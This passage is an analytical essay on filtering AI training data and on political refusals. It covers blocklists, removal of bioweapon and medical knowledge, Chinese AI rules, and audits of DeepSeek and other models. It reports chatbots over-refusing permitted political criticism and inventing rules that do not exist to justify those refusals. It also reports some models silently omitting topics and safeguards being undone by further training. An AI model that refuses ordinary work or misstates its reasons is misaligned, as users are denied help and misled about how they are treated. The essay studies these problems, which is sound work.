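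Classifiers are usually better than word lists, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiment found, but someone still has to decide what counts as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two toxicity classifiers that were supposed to detect similar things, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

### Error, bias or censorship

Some of these removals are plain mistakes. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for Hatebase. Ngo and colleagues had to edit another public list of bad words so that it wouldn't remove pages for mentioning Asians or Canadians.

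Mistakes amount to bias when they affect some groups more than others, even if the developer isn't prejudiced. Shutterstock's staff wanted to avoid embarrassing search suggestions, and C4's builders wanted to remove clutter, but the filtering mistakenly removed pages about gay people more often than other pages.

It's harder to call the loss of discussions about same-sex marriage censorship, because Wang and Göksel's definition and Cohen and Cohen's both require intention, and C4's builders didn't set out to suppress those discussions. They did intend to remove obscene pages, so on Wang and Göksel's definition the word list censored pornography but removed the marriage discussions by accident.

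The harm has been harder to excuse as accidental since 2021, when Dodge and colleagues published their findings and advised developers not to use blocklists. Developers have responded in different ways. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes several rules adopted from C4, but the word list isn't among them. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes a list of 36,289 words, an attempt to leave out words that would delete too much, and classifiers added to catch what the list missed. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a corpus that still excludes documents containing toxic words, as part of C4's filtering.

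A developer who uses such a list today without checking what it removes is best described as negligent. Like the owner of Howard's unlit garage, the developer can foresee the harm and could take reasonable steps to prevent it, such as reading a few hundred of the discarded pages.

Others knowingly accept a list that removes too much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment whose researchers wanted to remove stories and essays about AI turning against people. They wrote a new list with terms such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator", and designed it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also caught articles about science, software, ecology and the military. The researchers chose to accept this, which may be reasonable in an experiment.

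This new list arguably fits Messina's definition of censorship better than C4's does, because the researchers removed material they thought might be dangerous, while C4's builders removed obscenity because they thought it was useless. Yet C4's list seems to have done more harm to people with a reasonable complaint. Whether a filter counts as censorship is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish their word lists and figures on how often the lists flag text about different groups, so that outsiders can assess the harm without first proving what anyone intended.

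## What removing knowledge costs and what it prevents

Removing pages because they contain obscene words does a lot of damage and prevents fairly little harm. The case for removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon is much stronger. It is the best example for anyone who wants to separate ethics from censorship, because almost everybody accepts the aim. But that argument works only if developers can remove dangerous knowledge without losing much of the harmless knowledge around it, and if the list of dangerous subjects stays short.

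### Removing whole documents

Attackers could undo most earlier safeguards in open-weight models, including refusals, with a few hundred steps of further training. The researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* wanted a model with no dangerous knowledge to recover. Their filter had three steps:

1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
2. A blocklist of those terms flagged every document with at least two of them, which was less than 10% of the total.
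3. A classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of pretraining, except in the strictest version, which left this step out.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data. They compared the models on harmless questions about subjects close to bioweapons, such as how a strain of bird flu mutated as it spread through the air between mammals. Many of the answers were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four scored 46%. The researchers therefore left out the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question itself. On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they scored about as well as the unfiltered model.

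The filtered models also resisted tampering. When the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, they resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo those other safeguards, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could go further, but they think collecting the right text would be the hardest part, since the data and questions they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to produce.

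However, a filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore find what its developer removed, if the information is online. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the subject, stopped the model from answering this way, but nothing the researchers tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

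A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by removing the sensitive biology from the model, storing it in a separate library and opening the library only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. That would be much less intrusive than denying the knowledge to everyone, though someone would still have to decide whom to trust.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology by having another model rewrite the sensitive papers with errors and adding the results to the training data. The false papers did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores. If the method had worked, the models would have misled medical students as well as terrorists, which is the kind of distortion that Ball and Hackemann call manipulation.

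### Removing single words

A document filter has to keep or discard each document as a whole. One document in a more recent experiment reports a rise in leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sand flies, and attributes it to poor waste management caused by the war in Syria. If a developer wants a model that knows no medicine, keeping this document would teach the model some medicine, but discarding it would also remove information about the war.

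In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove only the medical tokens, which are words or parts of words. They had good reason to think short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early language model, had picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

The researchers chose medicine because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth removing. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field. A classifier scored every token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computing one. The researchers tried two methods. In one, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, which they call removal, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so the model couldn't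 see them.

They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared these methods with removing whole documents. The table gives the results for the largest models.

| | Removing documents | Removing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power wasted, as far as medicine is concerned | About 30-fold | Over 7,000-fold |
| Further training needed to restore medical knowledge, compared with a leading method of "unlearning" after pretraining | 1.5 times as much | 13 times as much |
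| Effect of training the model to refuse health questions | It refused ordinary questions almost as often | It refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise elsewhere |

The first row means that an unfiltered model needed less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one. The gap grew with model size, which suggests that filtering might work even better on the much larger models that companies sell.

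Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is harmless but closely related to the medical knowledge being removed, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. When the researchers varied how much they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, token filtering always reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

The filtered models also answered medical questions without any warning that they lacked medical knowledge. When asked about dry lips, one suggested cancer or heart disease. In a real product, a user who asked about genital warts would have been better off with a refusal than with the model's answer. A developer who removes a subject from the training data therefore has to train the model to decline questions about it.

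Rathi and Radford think this teaching worked because the model only had to distinguish words it had learned from words it hadn't. That distinction is crude, and the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease because both were unfamiliar. A developer who removed both subjects would struggle to make the model refuse questions about one while trying to answer questions about the other.

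### Broad subjects and narrow ones

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche scientific topic or toxicity does not seem to.

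Narrower restrictions are easier to justify but may be harder to enforce by filtering, which is awkward for people who defend a short list. Few people would object if a model couldn't explain how to make a virus more contagious. But to reliably remove that ability, a developer might have to filter out much of virology, and many doctors and students would object to that. Part of the difficulty, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, is that researchers don't yet know which training text produces which ability.

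Hacking is harder still to isolate, because a programmer who can find flaws to fix can also find them to exploit. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising during training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in post-training, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming.

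Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

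So the new training would have added 57.2 percentage points, and the removal eliminated 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. But the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That might save some software from attack, but it would hardly hinder an attacker with many possible targets. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the released model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in three simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

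These results show that a model can become a very good hacker mainly by becoming a very good programmer. A developer who wanted to remove much more of the hacking ability would probably have to remove programming knowledge that customers pay for. The results don't show that filtering fails against hacking in general. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining.

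Moonshot wanted only to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and it argued that open models also help people who defend old software. By that standard, a cut of 9.5 points is defensible, since nobody lost the ability to write ordinary code. But the cut prevents much less than the phrase "removed cyberattack material" suggests.

### What models lose when they never see hate

Hateful text is a different problem, because a model needs to have seen some of it to recognise it. Chatbots have to notice when a user is trying to get them to produce racist slogans, and moderators use language models to find abuse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and others, which found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

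Li and colleagues suspected that it would also make models harder to correct. A model represents concepts as directions in a mathematical space, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. They measured how entangled a concept is by its closest overlap with any other:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j

Here v_i is an arrow of length 1 in the concept's direction. A score of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and a score of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, the most entangled concept must score at least √(8 / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In a toy model of that size, a concept rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and it became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a model's training data, then trying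 to suppress it may disturb harmless concepts that point in nearly the same direction.

The researchers tested this on models with about a billion weights. They trained every model on the same amount of C4, the corpus that its builders had filtered with Shutterstock's word list. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the text. More 4chan data made the models better at detecting toxicity, but also more toxic without intervention. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity as they generated text, those trained on some 4chan data were less toxic than those trained on none. This benefit held only up to a certain share of 4chan data.

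Simple classifiers that detected toxicity from the models' internal activity were only about one percentage point more accurate, on average, when the models had trained on 4chan posts. The 4chan models also trained on more text overall, which may explain some of their gains in general knowledge. Commercial models train on so much of the web that their data probably contains plenty of hate even after filtering. The finding is a good reason not to aim for a perfectly clean corpus, but it provides little evidence about how much filtering is too much.

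Other evidence fits it fairly well. *Deep Ignorance* reports tests of another team's models, trained on data with toxic text filtered out, which didn't consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. It suggests that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on specific knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained without medical text can treat unfamiliar words as a warning sign. That sign is probably less useful to a model trained without hateful text, because it has still seen, in harmless sentences, most of the words that bigots use.

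*IF-GUIDE* (2025), by contrast, describes a method that finds the tokens most responsible for toxic output and weakens their influence during training. It cut toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model and up to three times compared with standard alignment methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that work on pretraining data can guard against harmful tendencies as well as harmful abilities. Some of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a model can be polite by default and still be easy to corrupt, or bad at spotting abuse in other people's writing.

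Removing hateful text from pretraining data is therefore much harder to defend than removing bioweapons research. It would probably fail the proportionality test, because a milder measure is available. A developer can let the model learn to recognise hateful text and then train it not to produce any, so that it can still help a student analyse propaganda.

### Whether unrestricted models help novices

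Even a precise filter is hard to justify if the knowledge it removes wouldn't have helped anyone do harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with work in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

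| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Beginners seem to learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading about it.

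The models did help somewhat. Participants who had them got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

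This is useful evidence against the claim that any chatbot could turn a novice into a bioterrorist in 2025, but it doesn't settle whether developers should remove the knowledge now. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It tested beginners, and a trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking the right questions. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

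Developers who publish their models' weights can't wait for better evidence, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By contrast, a company that finds its hosted chatbot too helpful can quickly add a guardrail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make bioweapons. That standard seems reasonable for bioweapons because so many lives are at stake. It would be a bad standard for everything else, since developers can hardly ever rule out that a piece of knowledge will help somebody do harm.

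### Whether short lists grow

Someone who accepts a filter for bioweapons may still worry that developers will extend it to other subjects. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers say the same method would work for other domains. Once a developer has built the filter, adding a subject takes little more than a new set of terms and examples, even if nobody initially intended to extend it. The researchers expect filtering to work well on precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, which may include the facts of a massacre.

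The evidence that lists grow is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and a plan to add detection for "individual harms". Shutterstock's list is a clearer case of expansion, because C4's builders put it to a new and much more drastic use. That kind of reuse may be a greater danger than a few extra words.

Developers also loosen restrictions. FineWeb's builders left out C4's list of blocked words, and Meta made Llama refuse less often on political topics. Developers often have a commercial reason to do this, because customers dislike a model that can't answer. But that incentive protects some knowledge much better than other knowledge. Moonshot had a strong commercial reason to keep ordinary programming in Kimi, while few companies would lose a sale over missing health advice for sex workers.

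Finding out whether lists usually grow would require comparing dated versions of the same developer's filters. Klyman's comparison covers a single month, so it can't show a trend. Developers also publish too little for outsiders to tell whether a filter that began with bioweapons still covers only bioweapons. *Deep Ignorance* found in August 2025 that even the leading developers who mentioned such filtering gave no precise details of it.

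## Government rules and refusals on political subjects

Most developers don't say which subjects they filter, but the Chinese government publishes a list of what it wants kept out of AI models. For each item on such a list, we can ask whether it restricts content that hurts people, whoever the content is about, or mainly shields the people who govern.

### What Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to unreleased research. Companies must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official statement of the country's values, and keep their models from producing banned content. The ban covers the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many other countries also restrict. It also covers inciting people to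 overturn the socialist system and "harming the nation's image", and those clauses can protect the state from criticism.

A company that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to regulators. If its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also do a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Regulators can take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

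A company can't easily measure harm to the nation's image, so technical standards turn the rules into tests. The first was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised version under the same title (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The revised version lists 31 risks, of which eight are classed as violations of socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information.

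| What the company prepares or checks | What the 2025 standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Blocklist | At least 10,000 keywords, including 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values, with weekly updates |
| Sources of training data | No source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Questions that test the model's answers | At least 2,000, with at least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
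| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with the model refusing at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500, with the model refusing at most 5% of a sample |

Some of these numbers are less binding than others. A catalogue entry lists the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), as "recommended", and the figures for keywords and refusals are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter measures in such a competitive industry. But the standard is meant to support the filing process, so a company that wants its chatbot approved has good reason to meet even the reference figures.

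The 2024 version also barred companies from training on any information that the authorities had blocked. The 2025 rules on training data omit that clause. In practice this may change little, because companies still have to filter out illegal and unhealthy content.

By 31 October 2026, companies in China had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications built on them, according to the internet regulator's notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026). *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the operators of Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie Bot and other chatbots had tightened their review of training data and answers during an enforcement campaign. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so Chinese regulators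 present much of their work as preventing harm.

The standard doesn't list the 10,000 keywords. Each company compiles its own list, which the standard doesn't require it to publish. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It's therefore hard to say whether the government or the company chose a particular forbidden word.

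The rules also limit how often a model can refuse. The questions it should not refuse must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that refused to answer whenever someone mentioned Chinese politics would fail. This protects users from some over-refusal. However, the model's answers must also avoid harming the national image, and the easiest way to pass both tests is to answer with the official view.

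### What audits of DeepSeek found

Of the English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored in *R1dacted*, it answered 97.3% with a stock reply favourable to China and openly refused only 2.7%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". In both the stock replies and the refusals, it skipped the step-by-step reasoning that it normally shows before an answer.

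R1 came out before the 2025 standard, but the 2024 version already had the same limits on refusals. That doesn't prove DeepSeek wrote the stock answers to pass the test. The percentages also cover only prompts that R1 had already censored, so they don't measure how often it censors political questions in general.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics, each as a social issue in China. The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have suppressed. For 12 topics (1.9%), they got an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), R1 mentioned the topic in its reasoning, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

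R1 stayed on the subject for 87% of the topics that had caused at least one article to be censored, although an answer can stay on the subject and still repeat the official line. It avoided questions about the legal system, politics and history most often, and Qiu and colleagues detected no avoidance of science, technology or the environment. Its final answers also tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and public mobilisation, and there is no obvious reason to remove these to prevent harm.

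The comparison with harmless topics is weaker evidence. R1 answered all 20 of them, including the Nobel Prize in Physics and the 9/11 attacks. But if it avoided such topics 11.1% of the time, it would still answer all 20 about one time in ten.

### Restrictions that all developers share

A researcher studying Chinese censorship has to separate it from ordinary safety rules. *R1dacted* calls a restriction "global" if other companies' models share it and "local" if only one model has it. For example, refusing to explain how to hack a bank is a global restriction, while refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is a local one.

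An earlier collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China was a poor test of censorship because many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to be set there. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of the collection. *R1dacted* therefore discarded any prompt that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe, and kept those that only R1 censored.

This comparison can find restrictions that one developer has added, but it is a poor way to judge whether they are justified. The three comparison models came from only two companies, OpenAI and Meta, so their agreement doesn't show a broad consensus. If every developer refused to criticise the king of Thailand, the restriction would be universal but would still protect the powerful. A developer could also be the first to block something dangerous.

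Models made outside China also refuse some political subjects. Yadav and colleagues built prompts from tweets censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, and from prompts about China. Most of the seven models they tested, which included American and French ones, still refused some political subjects after the researchers removed the sensitive request. Refusals could depend heavily on the country involved. Qwen 2.5 refused one request about China but complied with a similar one about France.

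### Open refusals and silent omissions

Users know that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when it silently leaves information out. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured both refusals, which they call hard censorship, and omissions, which they call soft censorship. They used 156,486 answers to the request "Tell me about [Person X]" from 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. The requests covered 2,371 political figures and were in the six official languages of the UN: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

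Refusals are fairly easy to count and made up 3.3% of the answers. Omissions are harder to count because someone has to decide what an answer should have included. Noels and colleagues used the models' combined answers as the standard. Another model labeled each answer by whether it linked the person to crimes such as genocide, or to advancing or violating particular human rights and UN development goals. If enough answers about Stalin mentioned accusations of genocide, an answer that left them out counted as soft censorship.

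All the models censored to some extent, mainly for their developers' home audiences. Some were much more restrictive about politicians from their developer's country than about foreign ones. Models tended to either refuse or omit information, and rarely did both, so an audit that counts only refusals could miss censorship by omission.

We would expect the home bias if companies fear their own governments, but also if they fear defamation suits or want to avoid spreading falsehoods before an election at home. The measure doesn't count an omission if most models leave out the same fact, so it can't detect a taboo that the whole industry shares. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

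### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined whether ten models treat some rulers more gently than others. The Board is a group of experts who make binding decisions about what Meta's platforms may remove, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. One of the models was Meta's, but the company had no role in the research.

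The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which either have no laws against such criticism or hardly enforce them. In each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader, a public office, a ruling party and the government as a whole.

In March 2026, the Board made seven kinds of request about every target. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. The last two asked for arguments or jokes in favour of violence. The Board repeated each request five times and, because of technical failures, got 13,524 of a possible 14,000 answers. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of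 the five countries' laws apply.

When asked for help criticising someone in power, the models refused 14% of requests in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal. The models refused requests for protest flyers more often than requests for limericks. By contrast, the average refusal rate for opinions was 41% in both groups, and for violence it was over 90% in both.

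The averages hide large differences between models. These are the rates for eight of them:

| Model | Refused criticism, permissive places | Refused criticism, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

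Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so a company's nationality or general philosophy can't fully explain the results. The two models that refused nothing show that developers can build a capable model without this bias. GPT-5.2 was also even-handed, but it achieved this by refusing almost a quarter of all requests.

### Policies that the models made up

Models often justified their refusals with rules that don't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey in four out of five attempts. In one refusal, it said it couldn't target world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It made none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince.

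In one refusal, Gemini 3 Pro's stated reason was that it didn't produce content attacking "specific world leaders", but it too made every flyer against Trump and Charles. In another, the stated reason was that it couldn't break Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so even the second refusal doesn't prove that Thai law was the cause. But the user has no way of knowing that the explanation is unreliable. A false rule stated with confidence is worse than a bare "I can't help with that", because it leads the user to believe that everyone gets the same treatment.

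Some refusals have a reasonable defence. Someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok could go to prison, so a model that hesitates to help may be protecting them. Concern for safety seems to have influenced the models' opinions. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, they mentioned "risk" in 57% of their explanations, compared with 12% for permissive governments.

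The pattern of refusals doesn't fit this defence very well. Turkey also punishes people who insult its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer against Erdoğan. A user in Brisbane runs little risk of arrest in Thailand, and a model could warn a user in Bangkok about the law and let her decide. A warning is much milder than a refusal, so the refusals would have trouble passing the proportionality test.

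Taiwan is another odd case because it protects free speech well, yet requests to criticise its authorities met the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of them, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't explain the difference, but Beijing's claim to the island may cause models to handle all Taiwanese politics as sensitive.

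The clearest sign of government influence came from the opinions that DeepSeek's models expressed. V3 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 answers it gave, and R1 did so in 84% of its 56 answers. R1 favoured the Turkish authorities only 2% of the time. A general reluctance to criticise governments would not explain that difference.

### What the Board could and couldn't establish

The Board says it can't tell why the models behaved as they did. It suspects that some of the weaker patterns come from training text and that the more consistent ones come from post-training. It used only a few prompts, all in English, and tested the underlying models with their cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so people using an ordinary app may get different responses.

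The comparison included only five places on each side. The Board's statistical model estimates that the odds of refusal are 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a plausible range of 2.75 to 27.1. We can be fairly confident that the gap exists, but much less confident about its size. The five restrictive countries also have more in common than their speech laws. For example, three are monarchies, although the models did mock King Charles, which suggests that royalty alone isn't the reason.

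The breakdown for Taiwan also appears to contain an error. Its figures for the Gemini models match the main text's rates for DeepSeek, and its figures for DeepSeek match the text's rates for Gemini, as if someone had swapped the labels. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 agree with the text.

The Board wants AI companies to do what some social media companies already do:

- disclose government requests that affect a model's answers, at any stage from training to use
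- publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law
- tell users when a law, a company rule or government pressure has shaped an answer, and name the country
- look for restrictions that a model has picked up by accident, and correct them
- explain a model's restrictions to the businesses and governments that build on it

Telling users the reason for a refusal is hard, because nobody may know whether it came from a law, a rule or an accident of training. A company can still stop its model from inventing reasons. Running the Board's test on each new model would also take few resources, because it needs only about 1,400 short answers per model.

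The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond before it published its story on the study, which ABC News ran as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission raised a different concern when it asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls that concern speculative but thinks the Board found a real problem. His contrast is useful because a regulator who looks only for companies with a political agenda will miss bias that nobody planned.

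### How censorship spreads through training text

A government can affect a foreign model without contacting the company that makes it. Suppose people write 500 web pages criticising a policy and 500 supporting it. Censors then delete 90% of the critical pages, leaving 50, or about 9% of the remaining total. If state media publish another 450 supportive pages, the critical share falls to 5%. A developer who copies all of this text without filtering it will train a model whose outputs suggest that hardly anyone objects to the policy.

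Chinese provides a natural experiment because people in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. Noels and colleagues report that Ahmed and Knockel found even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, but not when asked in Traditional Chinese. The models understood both scripts, so the most likely explanation is that they had learned each script from different text, and that the Simplified text had been censored in mainland China.

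Waight and colleagues similarly concluded in *Nature* in May 2026 that American models can absorb a foreign government's influence from text in other languages, according to ABC News. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, the answer was that people don't generally consider it one. When they asked in Chinese, the answer was that it depends on how you define "democracy". This is a mild example, and some people might prefer the Chinese answer, but a reader who uses only Chinese would not know that English speakers get a plainer one.

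This explanation works less well for the Oversight Board's results, because the Board asked everything in English, and Chinese censors have much less control over English text. English-language news seems a more plausible source, since it often reports that Thailand jails people for insulting the king. A model could learn from those reports that such criticism is illegal, and then apply its training against helping people break the law. Nobody has shown that accurate reporting about censorship helped to spread it in this way, but it would explain why Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté.

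### Whether suppression that nobody intended is censorship

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, and the developers presumably didn't intend their models to protect foreign rulers. Without such intent, neither Wang and Göksel nor Cohen and Cohen would call the models' behaviour censorship. Noels and colleagues don't require intent, because outsiders can rarely tell what a developer intended. The Oversight Board speaks of possible "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not anyone intended it.

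Much of the disagreement goes away if we consider each person's role separately. An official in Beijing who deletes an article to suppress it is a censor by any definition, but an American developer who later trains a model on the remaining articles is not. The model's answers are still a result of censorship, just as an encyclopaedia is if its writers never got to see the banned books.

The Thai case may be different again. If a model refuses to make the flyer for the user in Brisbane because it has learned that a law exists, there may be no censor who suppressed anything. The refusal looks more like over-refusal, because a developer whose model makes flyers against Trump and King Charles evidently allows political flyers, and hers was against the king of Thailand.

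These distinctions affect whom we should blame and what we should ask of them, but the loss is the same for the person who wanted the flyer. They also excuse developers only until the bias is known. Now that the Board and others have published their results, a company that doesn't check its models for this bias is choosing to leave it in place.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

Democracies also restrict AI. On 2 December 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. EU lawmakers added it by amending the AI Act, the union's main law on AI (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

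Elected politicians passed this ban and most people approve of it, but neither fact is enough to make it legitimate. A popular government could pass a popular law against mocking the president, and that law would still protect people in power.

A better reason is that we can identify the victim without mentioning the government. The victim is the person in the picture, who never agreed to it. The ban protects a schoolgirl as much as a minister, and it would still make sense after a change of government. A rule against harming the nation's image has no such victim. To apply it, an official has to decide which facts or opinions make the country look bad, and those will often be the ones that embarrass the official's own government.

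The EU ban also leaves people free to criticize it, ask a chatbot for the best case against it, and campaign for its repeal. A restriction on political criticism is much harder to correct, because it can suppress the complaints that would show it to be a mistake.

The ban is hardest to apply to satire. Cartoonists have drawn rulers naked for centuries, and a politician might try to use the ban against an obvious joke. A court could protect most such jokes by asking whether the image would pass for a real photograph. It would still have to decide how to treat a realistic fake that makes a serious political point, though the satirist could usually make the same point with a drawing.

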